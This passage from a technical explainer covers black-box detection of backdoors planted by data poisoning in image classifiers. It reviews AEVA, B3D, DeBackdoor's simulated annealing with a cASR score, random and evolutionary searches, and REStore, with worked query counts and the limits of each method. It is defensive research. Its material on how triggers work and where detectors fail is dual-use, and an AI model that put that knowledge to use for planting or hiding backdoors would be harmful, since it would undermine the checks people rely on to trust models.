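Calling m·p the perturbation μ and dropping the last term leaves x + μ, an ordinary image with something added to it. If a pixel has the value 0.6 and the trigger makes it white, the triggered value is 1, while adding the perturbation gives 1.6. The two differ by 0.6, and since pixel values never exceed 1, the difference is at most 1 for each value under the mask. Guo and colleagues conclude that

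loss of triggered image ≤ loss of x + μ + C·|m|

where C is the steepest rate at which the loss can change with any single value. They then minimise the loss of x + μ plus a penalty on the size of μ.

This bound holds for any differentiable model, but C can be very large in a deep network, and then the right-hand side barely constrains the left. Clean models have small adversarial perturbations too, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. AEVA also calculates a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a trigger has to work on all of them. The bound gives a reason to try the substitute problem, but it does not show that the solution reveals a backdoor.

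Guo and colleagues expect that a gradient estimated from queries can recover a trigger, because the adversarial perturbation that produces a backdoored label should be concentrated on a few pixels. Getting a model to classify a stop sign as a yield sign normally requires altering many pixels a little. But if the model has learned that a few pixels in the corner mean "speed limit", the most efficient way to get that label is to alter those pixels a lot.

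Guo and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, in the limit where the number of poisoned training images grows without bound. For a linear model, which adds up pixel values with fixed weights, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger's mask tends to zero. For kernel regression, which predicts by comparing an image with all the training images, the average perturbation outside the mask tends to zero. Neither lemma covers a deep network. Guo and colleagues mention a theory that infinitely wide networks behave like kernel methods, but they offer it as an aid to understanding, not a proof. Their own experiments are also far from the limit, since they poisoned only about 10% of the training images.

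The evidence for real networks therefore comes from experiments. Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger and calculated perturbations. They scaled each perturbation so that its absolute values added up to 1, then recorded its largest value, the peak. For the backdoored label, 53% of the peaks were higher than any peak for a clean label. The other 47% fell within the clean range, so a single image is often not enough to detect the backdoor.

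Trying several images and keeping the highest peak improves the odds. If each image has a 47% chance of giving an unremarkable peak, the chance that six images all do so is 0.47⁶, or about 1%, and the backdoored label stands out with a probability of

1 − 0.47⁶ ≈ 99%

This calculation assumes that the six images are independent, although they all pass through the same model. If a backdoor generally produces weak peaks, more images will not help much. AEVA uses 40 images per class. With that many, the formula would give a chance of failure below one in a trillion, yet AEVA got 20 of 240 backdoored CIFAR-10 models wrong. The outlier test may have caused some of those errors, but the 99% is not the method's detection rate.

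### What AEVA can read from a label

AEVA estimates each gradient from 200 small random changes to an image near the boundary of the target class. It scores a change +1 if the model returns the target label and −1 otherwise. Before combining the changes, it subtracts the average score from each score, which B3D's algorithm does not do. If 120 of the 200 changes return the target label, the average is 0.2, so those changes each get a weight of 0.8 and the other 80 each get −1.2.

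There is a proof that, as the random changes become very small, the estimate points on average in exactly the direction of the true gradient. But a single estimate can be far off. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, an estimate from 200 directions is typically nearly 80 degrees from the true gradient, assuming the boundary is roughly flat nearby.

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of classes. AEVA tests every label against 40 images from each of the other classes. For ten classes, that is 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 perturbations, and estimating one gradient for each takes 720,000 queries in total. For 200 classes, it takes 318 million. Guo and colleagues found that images from only eight of the 200 classes were enough to detect most backdoors, which would reduce the total to about 13 million. All these totals are several times higher if each perturbation takes several steps to find.

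AEVA also discards some information because it counts only whether the target label came back. If a change to the image switches the label from "stop" to "yield", AEVA ignores it when the target is "speed limit". Hwang and Seok show that using such information can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. They constructed two families of 24 possible backdoored models each, with a different working trigger for each model, and considered an inspector who knows all 24 models in a family but not which one she has. She needs up to 23 queries in either family if she learns only whether the target label came back, but at most 4 in one family and 7 in the other if she sees the predicted label.

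In both families, the same triggers work for the same models, and every query returns each label equally often across the 24 models. The families differ only in which models return which wrong labels. With 48 models, the numbers are 47, 5 and 15. Hwang and Seok trained real classifiers that behave this way, so the effect is not purely theoretical. But they designed the wrong labels to be informative, and no real inspector has a list of all the models she might be facing. It is still unknown how much the wrong labels of an ordinary backdoored classifier would help her.

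### How well AEVA did

Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64-by-64-pixel images). They used five architectures and four kinds of attack. For each label, AEVA adds up the highest peaks over the other classes, and it flags the label if its anomaly index exceeds 4. They chose this threshold using a separate set of backdoored and clean models.

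| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models identified | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean models identified | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

*Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis*, the code page of Guo, Li and Liu (2022), lists the peak values for all ten labels of one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. The backdoored label has a peak value of 0.364, while the other nine lie between 0.163 and 0.207. The anomaly index is 10.5 for the backdoored label and at most 1.6 for the rest, so the test easily detects the backdoor in a model like this one.

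AEVA's percentages look slightly worse than B3D's, but the two teams counted differently. Guo and colleagues count a backdoored model as identified only if AEVA flags the right label and no other. Under that rule, B3D would identify 130 of 150 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 (86.7%) and 71 of 129 on the traffic signs (55%), so most of the apparent gap comes from the scoring. The models and triggers also differ, so these figures do not show that AEVA is the better detector.

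With labels alone, AEVA comes close to methods that have the weights. For the four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, its overall accuracy was 91.5% to 94.4%, compared with 94.2% to 95.8% for Neural Cleanse. On Tiny ImageNet it did better than Neural Cleanse, with 96.7% to 99.6% compared with 91.6% to 96.7%. However, AEVA's output is less useful to an inspector than B3D's because it gives her only a suspicious label, whereas B3D produces a trigger that she can stamp on new images to confirm the backdoor.

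AEVA becomes less accurate when the perturbation can spread over more of the image. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was at least 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, under 5% of the image, but AEVA could not identify the label for larger ones. Accuracy fell to 81.7% with two different triggers for the same label and to 48.3% with three. Guo and colleagues recovered much of this loss by adding up the five highest values instead of taking only the highest, which raised accuracy to 93.3% for two triggers and 88.3% for three.

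The outlier test also assumes that most labels are clean, so it becomes less reliable when several are backdoored. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was at least 78.3% with fewer than three backdoored labels out of ten, and fell with more. Guo and colleagues reply that such attacks are easier to notice in other ways. On Tiny ImageNet, planting backdoors for more than 14 of the 200 labels lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points. A buyer would find that drop hard to notice without a clean version of the model for comparison.

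Queries work better for faint triggers that cover the whole image. To react to a pattern blended in at 10%, a model has to be sensitive to very small changes everywhere. When slight random noise was added to clean CIFAR-10 images, models with such a backdoor misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for clean models. An inspector can run this test with a few hundred queries, using only the labels the model returns. But models with a faint 4-by-4-pixel trigger misclassified only 1.4% of the noisy images, which an inspector could easily overlook.

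Popovic and colleagues object that both B3D and AEVA concentrate on patches and assume a single target label for all images. The second assumption fails for an all-to-all backdoor. No single planted pattern sends every class to the same label, so B3D has no small trigger to find. AEVA treats each source class separately and might detect a peak for one of them, but every label would have such a peak, so the outlier test would flag none.

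## How does simulated annealing search for a trigger?

An inspector can also search for a trigger without estimating gradients. She tests a candidate, changes it slightly, tests the new version and keeps one of the two. Popovic and colleagues' detector, DeBackdoor, repeats this up to 10,000 times for each target label. It chooses between the two versions using simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps the worse one because further changes to it may lead to a better candidate.

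The method needs only a score for each candidate, so it works with any trigger the inspector can apply to an image, including one that warps the whole picture. DeBackdoor also evaluates each label separately, by how well the trigger found for that label works, so its result does not depend on most labels being clean.

### Hill climbing

The simplest rule, called hill climbing, is to keep whichever candidate scores higher and to stop when no small change helps. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, call it iterative improvement and note that it usually gets stuck in a local optimum, a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best overall.

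Suppose the inspector slides a white square along the bottom of the image, one pixel at a time. The attacker planted the trigger at position 6, and the score measures how close the model comes to predicting "speed limit":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

At position 2, the square happens to hide some lettering, which slightly lowers the model's confidence in the correct labels. A search that starts at position 1 moves to position 2 and stops, because positions 1 and 3 both score lower. To reach the better optimum at position 6, it would first have to accept a 0.02 drop in score, which is the barrier between that optimum and the local one at position 2.

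The usual remedy is to repeat the climb from several random starting points and keep the best result. That would work well here, since every climb from position 4 or beyond ends at position 6. It works less well when there are many local optima and few starting points lead to the best one.

### The Metropolis rule

Simulated annealing gets past barriers with a rule from physics. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, introduced it to simulate a collection of atoms at a fixed temperature. At each step, the computer moves one atom by a small random amount and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. If the energy does not rise, the move stands. If it does rise, the move stands with probability

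exp(−ΔE / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. To apply the rule, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the move if the number is below this probability. After many steps, low-energy arrangements turn up more often than high-energy ones, and the lower the temperature, the more they dominate.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who were working on computer design, replaced the energy with whatever quantity they wanted to minimise and lowered the temperature in stages. They compared this to growing a crystal from a melted substance, where slow cooling can produce a single crystal but rapid cooling leaves defects or produces a glass. Hill climbing corresponds to cooling the system to zero at once. They used annealing to divide circuits between chips, to place and wire components, and to plan routes through up to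 several thousand cities.

A trigger search tries to raise a score instead of lowering an energy, so the sign changes and the constant disappears:

p = exp((new score − current score) / T)

The temperature is now a number in the same units as the score. The step from position 2 to position 3 loses 0.02, so the probability p of accepting it is 98% at a temperature of 1, 78% at 0.08 and 14% at 0.01. At high temperatures the search wanders at random because it accepts almost every step, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes hill climbing.

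Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that a solution's coarse features settle while the temperature is still fairly high, and its details settle later. Suppose moving a patch off the right position worsens the score by 0.10, while getting one of its pixels wrong worsens it by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.03, the search accepts the first change 4% of the time and the second 72%. The patch therefore mostly stays in place while its pixels continue to vary.

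Annealing had mixed results in other fields. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, report that it consistently found shorter routes through a set of cities than repeated hill climbing did, but consistently longer ones than a specialised algorithm for that problem. On another problem, the choice of temperature schedule changed the quality of the solution by up to 10%. They recommend annealing mainly for its generality, since it can find good solutions even when the problem's structure is poorly understood. An inspector who does not know what kind of trigger she is looking for faces much the same situation.

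### cASR: a score that changes before any label does

Annealing does not use gradients, but a flat attack success rate (ASR) is still a problem. If a move leaves the score unchanged, the acceptance probability is exp(0) = 1, so the search always accepts the move. With ASR as the score, a search starting from a patch that flips no labels would drift at random until it found a patch that flipped one.

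Popovic and colleagues therefore use a continuous version, cASR. For each triggered image, they calculate the margin

δ = (probability of the target label) − (highest probability of any other label)

The margin is positive exactly when the model predicts the target label. ASR gives each image a 1 if its margin is positive and a 0 if it is negative, then averages these values. To get cASR, they replace the jump from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

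cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here b is the number of clean images, the sum runs over those images, and λ sets the steepness of the curve. An image with a margin of zero contributes 0.5. When λ = 0, every image contributes 0.5 regardless of the model's output, and as λ grows without limit, cASR approaches ASR.

The table applies the formula with λ = 0.6 to four invented images, before and after the inspector moves a white square one pixel towards the planted position. The probability columns list the target label's probability first, then that of the most probable other label.

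| Image | Before: probabilities | δ | Term | After: probabilities | δ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06, 0.90 | −0.84 | 0.377 | 0.12, 0.84 | −0.72 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.463 | 0.38, 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.48 | −0.03 | 0.496 | 0.46, 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.574 | 0.74, 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.585 |

At both the old and new positions, only image 4 receives the target label, so ASR stays at 25%. The average of the terms rises from 0.477 to 0.490, and the search keeps the new position.

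With λ = 100, the terms for images 1 and 2 would be nearly zero before and after the move. Almost all of the change in cASR would come from image 3, which is close to flipping, and progress on the other images would barely affect it. Popovic and colleagues tried several values of λ on a subset of their models and found that 0.6 separated clean from backdoored models best. They shortened the searches for this test because longer ones separated the models perfectly, which would have hidden any difference between the values.

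They also suggest that cASR partly explains why DeBackdoor did better than B3D and AEVA in their tests. Their evidence is that results got worse as λ increased, which they say made the objective more like those of the two earlier detectors. This is plausible for AEVA, which uses only labels, but it does not fit B3D, which minimises a smooth loss calculated from the model's probabilities.

### Values the formula cannot produce

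The published definition of cASR does not match the published results. Popovic and colleagues define it on the model's output probabilities, "e.g. after softmax", which is the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so with λ = 0.6 the lowest and highest possible values of cASR are

1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.354 and 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) = 0.646

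Yet the averages they report range from 10.2% to 99.9%, and their standard rule flags a model when its cASR exceeds 95%. An inspector who used the formula as written would never flag a model, even one with an obvious backdoor.

To get 99.9% from a margin of 1, λ would have to be at least 6.9. With λ at 0.6, the margin would have to be about 11.5, which is possible if margins come from the raw scores, before softmax. An inspector who sees only probabilities can calculate the same margins, because the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For image 1, the margin before the move would then be ln(0.06) − ln(0.90) = −2.7 instead of −0.84. Over the four images, cASR would rise from 0.436 to 0.475, about three times the increase in the table.

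Popovic and colleagues may instead have measured probabilities in percent, so that a lead of 11.5 percentage points was enough for 99.9%, or they may have rescaled the results. They describe 0.6 as a compromise, since higher values make cASR jumpy and lower ones make it a poor approximation of ASR. With softmax probabilities, cASR would stay between 0.35 and 0.65, which would already be a poor approximation, so raw scores or some rescaling are more likely. Their paper does not resolve the discrepancy. The correlation of 0.9998 it reports between cASR and ASR does not help, because stretching or shifting a scale leaves a correlation unchanged.

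For the verdict, the inspector can avoid the problem by counting how many of her images receive the target label, which gives the ordinary ASR without further queries. But the scale of cASR matters during the search, because the acceptance rule divides each drop in cASR by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.98, the search would accept a drop from the top of the scale to the bottom 74% of the time if the scale ran from 0.354 to 0.646, but only 36% of the time if it ran from 0 to 1. Anyone who rebuilds DeBackdoor with a different scale has to adjust the temperature too.

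### One run, step by step

The inspector first picks a target label and a trigger template, which is a family of triggers such as patches or warps. For a patch, the search then runs as follows:

1. Generate a random patch.
2. Make a neighbour of it by changing the value of one pixel in the patch, moving the patch, or altering its shape.
3. Apply the neighbour to the clean images, query the model and calculate cASR.
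4. Keep the neighbour if its cASR is higher. Otherwise, keep it with probability p and discard it with probability 1 − p.
5. Lower the temperature and return to the second step, until the search has used up its fixed number of steps.

She then starts again with the next target label. Popovic and colleagues search for each label separately because a trigger that works for one class does not work for the others.

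The temperature at step k of a search with s steps is

T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

The constant ε determines how quickly the temperature falls. Writing the formula over a common denominator gives

T = ε · (s − k) / ((k + ε)(s + ε))

which shows that the temperature reaches exactly zero at the last step. Popovic and colleagues describe an acceptance probability that starts near 1 and approaches 0, but their paper does not give the value of ε. The Python code that Popovic and colleagues released in January 2025 is the place to look for it, and for the scaling of cASR.

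The next table uses the standard Metropolis rule with ε = 100, chosen for illustration, and 10,000 steps:

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting a loss of 0.02 | Chance of accepting a loss of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.490 | 96% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 78% | 29% |
| 2,500 | 0.029 | 50% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.0097 | 13% | 0.003% |
| 9,000 | 0.0011 | 0.000001% | practically 0 |

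With these settings, the search accepts almost any move for the first few hundred steps. Halfway through, it still crosses a barrier of 0.02 after about eight attempts on average, but a barrier of 0.10 would take about 30,000 attempts, more than the entire search makes. By the last thousand steps, the search is effectively hill climbing.

The value of ε makes a large difference. With ε = 1, the chance of accepting a loss of 0.02 would fall to 13% by step 100, so the search would spend nearly all its time climbing. With ε = 1,000, the chance would still be 77% at step 5,000. An inspector cannot know in advance which value suits the model she is inspecting, because the right temperature depends on the height of the barriers. If she had the skill and equipment to train a small model, she could plant a backdoor in it and tune ε on that.

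The published algorithm returns whichever trigger it holds when it stops. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis recommend recording the best candidate seen so far. This makes sense for a trigger search because the search may find an excellent patch at step 800, leave it while the temperature is high and never return to it. Storing the best patch takes no extra queries.

Popovic and colleagues prefer annealing to hill climbing, citing theorems about its convergence and arguing that it avoids local optima better. They support the second claim with an experiment on the number of steps, but it shows only that longer annealing runs separate clean from backdoored models better than shorter ones. The experiment does not include a search without the temperature, and the only other settings they varied were the number of clean images and λ. DeBackdoor's detection results are close to perfect in most of their tests,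 but these experiments do not show how much of that comes from accepting worse candidates. A fair comparison would be ten hill climbs of 1,000 steps each, which would take as many queries as one annealing run.

B3D and AEVA follow estimated gradients, though they have also been described as hill climbing. Like hill climbing, they can get stuck in local optima. B3D draws its candidates at random from a distribution, so it may step over a small barrier by luck early in the search, but it has no rule for deliberately accepting a worse position.

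### What the search varies for each kind of trigger

To look for a different kind of trigger, the inspector changes the template, which determines what a candidate consists of and what counts as a neighbour. The objective and the acceptance rule stay the same. Popovic and colleagues describe four templates.

A **patch** has a position, a size, a shape and a pattern. The inspector must limit the patch's size, because otherwise the search could cover most of the picture and paint in features of a speed limit sign.

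A **blended trigger** uses the same equation, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, but covers the whole image and allows each value of m to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For a pixel value of 0.6 and a pattern value of 1, m = 0.1 gives 0.64, which is slightly closer to the pattern, while m = −0.1 gives 0.56, which is slightly further away. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the search has to set 1,024 values of m and 3,072 colour values, or 4,096 numbers in all. If each move changed one number, 10,000 steps would change each number only two or three times on average. The search can succeed only if a roughly correct pattern already raises the target label's probability, or if each move changes many values at once.

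A **warp** moves pixels instead of changing their colours. The template follows WaNet, an attack that bends the picture slightly. The attacker draws a small grid of random arrows, scales them to a standard size and multiplies them by a strength, then stretches the grid to the size of the image, fills in the arrows between the grid points and clips the result. Each pixel of the triggered image then comes from a slightly shifted place in the original. The shift is the same for every picture, but the resulting colour changes depend on the picture, so no single patch or blend reproduces them.

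The search only has to find the shifts at the points of a small grid, which determine the shift of every pixel. Each grid point has one horizontal and one vertical value, so a 3 by 3 grid has 18 numbers and a 6 by 6 grid has 72. Popovic and colleagues search grids of 3, 4, 5 and 6 points per side, the sizes in the original attack. With so few numbers to find, the problem is far smaller than the search for a blended trigger, and 1,000 steps were enough. But the search benefits from knowing how the attacker made the trigger. A warp with much finer detail than a 6 by 6 grid can produce would lie outside the template.

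**Learned noise** is harder to describe with a few numbers. In the LIRA attack, the attacker trains a second network along with the classifier that adds faint noise, different for each image. To match the trigger exactly, the inspector would have to reconstruct that network. Popovic and colleagues instead search for a single noise pattern that works on all images, using the blended template with a tighter limit on its strength. They found that models with a LIRA backdoor also respond to such fixed patterns, which they regard as a by-product of the attacker's training. Here too, 1,000 steps were enough. If each move changed only one colour value, 1,000 steps could change at most a third of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, so each move presumably changes many values.

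The search can also find by-products when the planted trigger is an ordinary patch. On 125 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, Popovic and colleagues compared the texture of the recovered patches with that of the planted ones, on a scale where identical textures score 1. The recovered patches scored 0.021 and random ones 0.007. On handwritten digits, which are simpler images, the recovered patches scored 0.842. The recovered patches usually had a higher ASR than the planted ones, although most looked nothing like them.

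### How many queries it takes

Popovic and colleagues recommend 32 clean images and, for patches and blended triggers, 10,000 steps. If the program remembers the score of the current trigger, each step needs 32 queries for the neighbour, and a search for one label takes

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 queries

The published algorithm scores both the current trigger and the proposed one at every step, which doubles the total to 640,000 queries. Scoring the current trigger again is redundant as long as the images stay the same. It would be useful only if the inspector drew a new batch at each step, since one trigger might then score better merely because it was tested on easier images.

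With stored scores, annealing takes 13.8 million queries for the 43 traffic sign classes and 3.2 million for ten labels, a tenth of what B3D would need for 1,000 iterations per label on batches of the same size. B3D uses 3,232 queries for one gradient estimate from 100 random directions, and annealing can test 101 candidates with the same number. Each test shows only whether one particular change helped, but the result is exact for the inspector's 32 images, apart from any rounding by the interface.

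On her own hardware, she would not wait long. Popovic and colleagues report the time per label on a single V100, a graphics processor for data centres:

| | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, traffic signs | Small network, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66 s | 60 s | 16 s |
| Blended | 53 s | 49 s | 14 s |
| Warp | 18 s | 15 s | 6 s |
| Learned noise | 9 s | 5 s | 2 s |

At these speeds, a patch search takes about 11 minutes for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 and 43 minutes for the 43 traffic signs. The searches for different labels are independent, so an inspector with several processors can run them in parallel. Search time also grows in proportion to the number of weights in the model, at a rate that depends on the architecture.

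The same work takes much longer over a network connection. At 10 milliseconds per query, a patch search would take 53 minutes for one label, almost nine hours for ten labels and 38 hours for 43, unless the service accepted many images at once. The 32 queries within a step can run in parallel, but the steps of a single search must run in sequence because each neighbour depends on which trigger the search last kept.

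Using only 32 images tends to make the final score too high, because the search tries thousands of triggers on the same images and favours those that do well on them. A trigger with a true ASR of 90% works on at least 31 of 32 images about 16% of the time, and among thousands of similar candidates the search will probably find some that do. The inspector should therefore test the final trigger on clean images that she did not use in the search. Testing it on 200 images takes 200 queries. Popovic and colleagues found that larger batches separated clean from backdoored models better but took longer, and they considered 32 images sufficient.

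These totals assume an all-to-one backdoor. For backdoors that depend on the source class, Popovic and colleagues fill the batch with images from one class at a time and look for the pair of source and target classes with the highest cASR. If an all-to-all backdoor has a single trigger, the inspector can choose any source class and search the other 42 traffic sign labels, which takes 13.4 million queries. For a one-to-one backdoor, she does not know which source class the attacker chose, so she may have to search all 1,806 pairs. With patches, this would take 578 million queries, or about 30 hours on one V100 and 67 days at 10 milliseconds per query. She would also need 32 clean images of every class, 1,376 in all, instead of 32 for the whole search.

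## Which other searches work without gradients?

Simulated annealing keeps one candidate trigger at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one. Random search also keeps one candidate but never accepts a worse one. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and combines them. B3D, which estimates gradients, keeps a probability distribution over triggers and discards each round's candidates after updating it. Keeping more candidates lets a search follow several promising triggers at once, but testing each one takes queries.

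Researchers developed most of these searches for adversarial attacks on untampered classifiers. They designed two of the methods below, REStore and a 2022 search for polygons and filters, to inspect models.

### Random search: one candidate, improvements only

Random search is hill climbing with randomly proposed changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, used it for attacks that alter a small part of an image as strongly as they like. It requires the classifier's score for every class. The version they designed for patches works like this:

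1. Fill a patch with randomly placed squares, with each colour channel fully on or fully off, and put it somewhere in the image.
2. Propose either a new position near the current one or a new colour for a random square within the patch.
3. Query the model and keep the change only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller moves and squares, and finish by changing one colour channel at a time.

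Large early moves partly replace the temperature, because they can jump over a barrier. In the earlier example of a white square sliding along the bottom of the image, a search that moved one pixel at a time got stuck at position 2, with a score of 0.45. A two-pixel move from there reaches position 4, which scores 0.47, so even a search that accepts only improvements would make that move.

Croce and colleagues also calculated how many queries random search needs on a simple linear model, in which switching a pixel changes the score by a fixed amount. The search holds k of the d pixels and swaps one at a time, and it succeeds once all k are among the m most effective. If i of them already are, a random swap adds another with probability

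(k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k)

The expected number of queries is the sum of the inverses of these probabilities for i = 0 to k − 1. For nine pixels in a 32-by-32 image, this gives about 275 queries if any nine of the best 100 are good enough, but about 14,000 if the search must find the best nine. Measuring every pixel's effect separately would take 1,025 queries. Random search is therefore efficient when many different patches would work. The calculation may not apply to a backdoored network, because a trigger's pixels may have an effect only in combination, in which case swapping in one of them changes nothing.

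The experiment closest to an inspector's task concerned universal patches. Croce and colleagues looked for a single patch that would make a classifier assign a chosen label to images of any other class, wherever in the picture it appeared. The patches measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and the classifier was an untampered VGG network trained on ImageNet. The search measured the loss on 30 images and switched to new images and positions every 10,000 queries, so that the patch would not fit just one batch. Averaged over ten target labels, the success rates were:

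| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random search, patch version described above | 70.8% |
| Random search with moves from an earlier attack | 72.9% |
| Two methods using gradients estimated from queries | 35.1% and 45.8% |
| Two methods using exact gradients of a different network | 1.3% and 3.3% |

Random search did much better than estimated gradients here, although the comparison covers only one network and ten labels. The result also shows that a working patch does not prove a model has a backdoor, because a model nobody has tampered with can also respond to such patterns, called natural triggers. In this untampered classifier, a patch covering 5% of the image forced the chosen label about 70% of the time.

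Croce and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per patch, but they define a query as one evaluation of the objective. If that definition also applies here, where each evaluation covers 30 images, the budget was three million single-image queries. An annealing run of 10,000 steps on 32 images uses about one-ninth as many.

Random search can even outperform methods with exact gradients when the hard part is choosing which pixels to change. In attacks on single ImageNet images that could change at most 50 pixels, the VGG network misclassified 98.2% of images under random search and 87.0% under the best attack with access to the weights. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete choice of pixels, which continuous optimisation handles poorly. An inspector faces the same choice when searching for a mask whose pixels are either on or off.

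### Evolutionary search: a population

An evolutionary search tests many candidates, favours the better ones and produces new candidates by combining or altering them. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) reviews several attacks of this kind. One of them, the one-pixel attack, changes a single pixel of an image and sometimes needs thousands of queries.

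The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. To make a new candidate, the program takes an old one and adds a fraction of the difference between two others. For example, if the three candidates' pixels are in columns 10, 20 and 14 and the fraction is 0.5, the new column is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. The moves depend on the differences between candidates, so they shrink as the candidates gather around a good solution, without a preset schedule.

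Lapid and colleagues' own method, QuEry Attack, changes the whole image slightly. It uses the classifier's raw scores, and its objective is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, plus a penalty for large changes. The first population consists of copies of the image with random vertical stripes. In each generation, the program:

- keeps the best image unchanged;
- chooses parents by drawing a few images at random and taking the best of them;
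- swaps a run of pixels between two parents to make two new images;
- adds a version of each new image with a randomly placed square altered.

It stops as soon as one image gets a wrong label.

Lapid and colleagues compared QuEry Attack with Square Attack, the random search that inspired the moves in Sparse-RS. Each method attacked 200 images per network and could change each colour value by at most 6 of 255 levels. The ranges cover three networks on each dataset:

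| | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: median queries | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEry Attack | 99.5–100% | 77–276 | 91.0–99.0% | 428–741 |
| Square Attack | 99.0–100% | 86–263 | 87.0–95.5% | 449–890 |

Keeping a population made little difference on ImageNet and helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, though Square Attack had the higher success rate on one of the three CIFAR-10 networks. With a limit of 24 levels, QuEry Attack needed a median of one query on ImageNet, because random stripes alone usually fooled the classifier and left little need for a search.

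Neither this comparison nor the one by Croce and colleagues included simulated annealing, so they do not show whether an inspector would do better with annealing, random search or a population-based search. Popovic and colleagues compared an annealing-based detector with B3D and AEVA in 2025, but the three detectors also differ in their objectives and in the triggers they look for.

### One image or every image

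Query counts from attacks on single images don't predict well how many queries a model inspection will need, because a trigger has to work on many images at once. A change to the trigger that helps with one kind of sign may hurt with another.

Croce and colleagues' patch experiments on the VGG network illustrate the difference. Random search used 2,160 queries on average to give one image any wrong label, and succeeded 87.8% of the time with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. It used 22,912 queries on average when the label was chosen in advance, and succeeded 72.7% of the time, even though the patch had four times the area. The universal patches were larger still, and the search for them had a budget of 100,000 evaluations, each on 30 images.

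A backdoor makes part of the inspector's task easier because the attacker has already trained the classifier to respond to a small pattern on nearly every image. Results on untampered classifiers may therefore overstate how hard it is to make one pattern work on many images, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to find a planted pattern.

An inspector could adapt evolutionary search by treating each patch as a candidate and using cASR as its score. Lapid and colleagues cite earlier work that evolved a universal perturbation in a similar way, with each member of the population serving as a mask for any image. With 50 patches and 32 clean images, one generation takes 1,600 queries, so 200 generations take 320,000, the same as an annealing run of 10,000 steps. All the queries in a generation can run at once, so if a remote service accepts large batches, the inspector waits for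 200 rounds of answers instead of 10,000. However, she also has far fewer chances to use earlier results to choose new patches.

Attackers have also used simulated annealing and, in *Color Backdoor* (2023), particle swarms to design triggers.

### REStore: reaching a rare event in stages

Almost no randomly generated patches will activate a backdoor. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) treats finding one that does as a rare event and uses importance splitting, a method for simulating rare events by replacing one very hard target with a series of easier ones.

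Suppose one random patch in a million gives the target label an average probability of at least 0.90. The inspector sets five lower thresholds on the way, chosen so that a tenth of the patches that pass one threshold also pass the next:

| Stage | Average probability of the target label | Share of the previous group that passes | Share of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
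| 2 | at least 0.08 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | at least 0.14 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | at least 0.27 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | at least 0.52 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | at least 0.90 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The six probabilities multiply to 0.1⁶, or one in a million. She starts with 100 random patches, of which about ten pass the first threshold. She makes ten copies of each patch that passes and then makes ten small random changes to every copy, undoing any change that takes it below the threshold. This gives her 100 different patches that all pass the first threshold, and about ten of them should pass the second. She doesn't have to know the thresholds in advance, because she can set each one at the score of the tenth-best patch.

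After five rounds of copying and changing, about ten patches pass the final threshold. She has tested 100 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,100 patches on 32 clean images each, which takes 163,200 queries. Drawing patches at random would take a million attempts on average, or 32 million queries.

A search with a guaranteed chance of success would need more queries. Hwang and Seok prove how many are enough when a search draws every candidate independently and learns nothing from earlier ones. Suppose one patch in a million works, every patch has an attack success rate (ASR) either above 95% or below 35%, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of failure. By their formula, the search would then test 3.7 million patches on 109 images each, using about 400 million queries. This number is sufficient but not minimal, and dropping bad patches after a few images would eliminate most of the queries.

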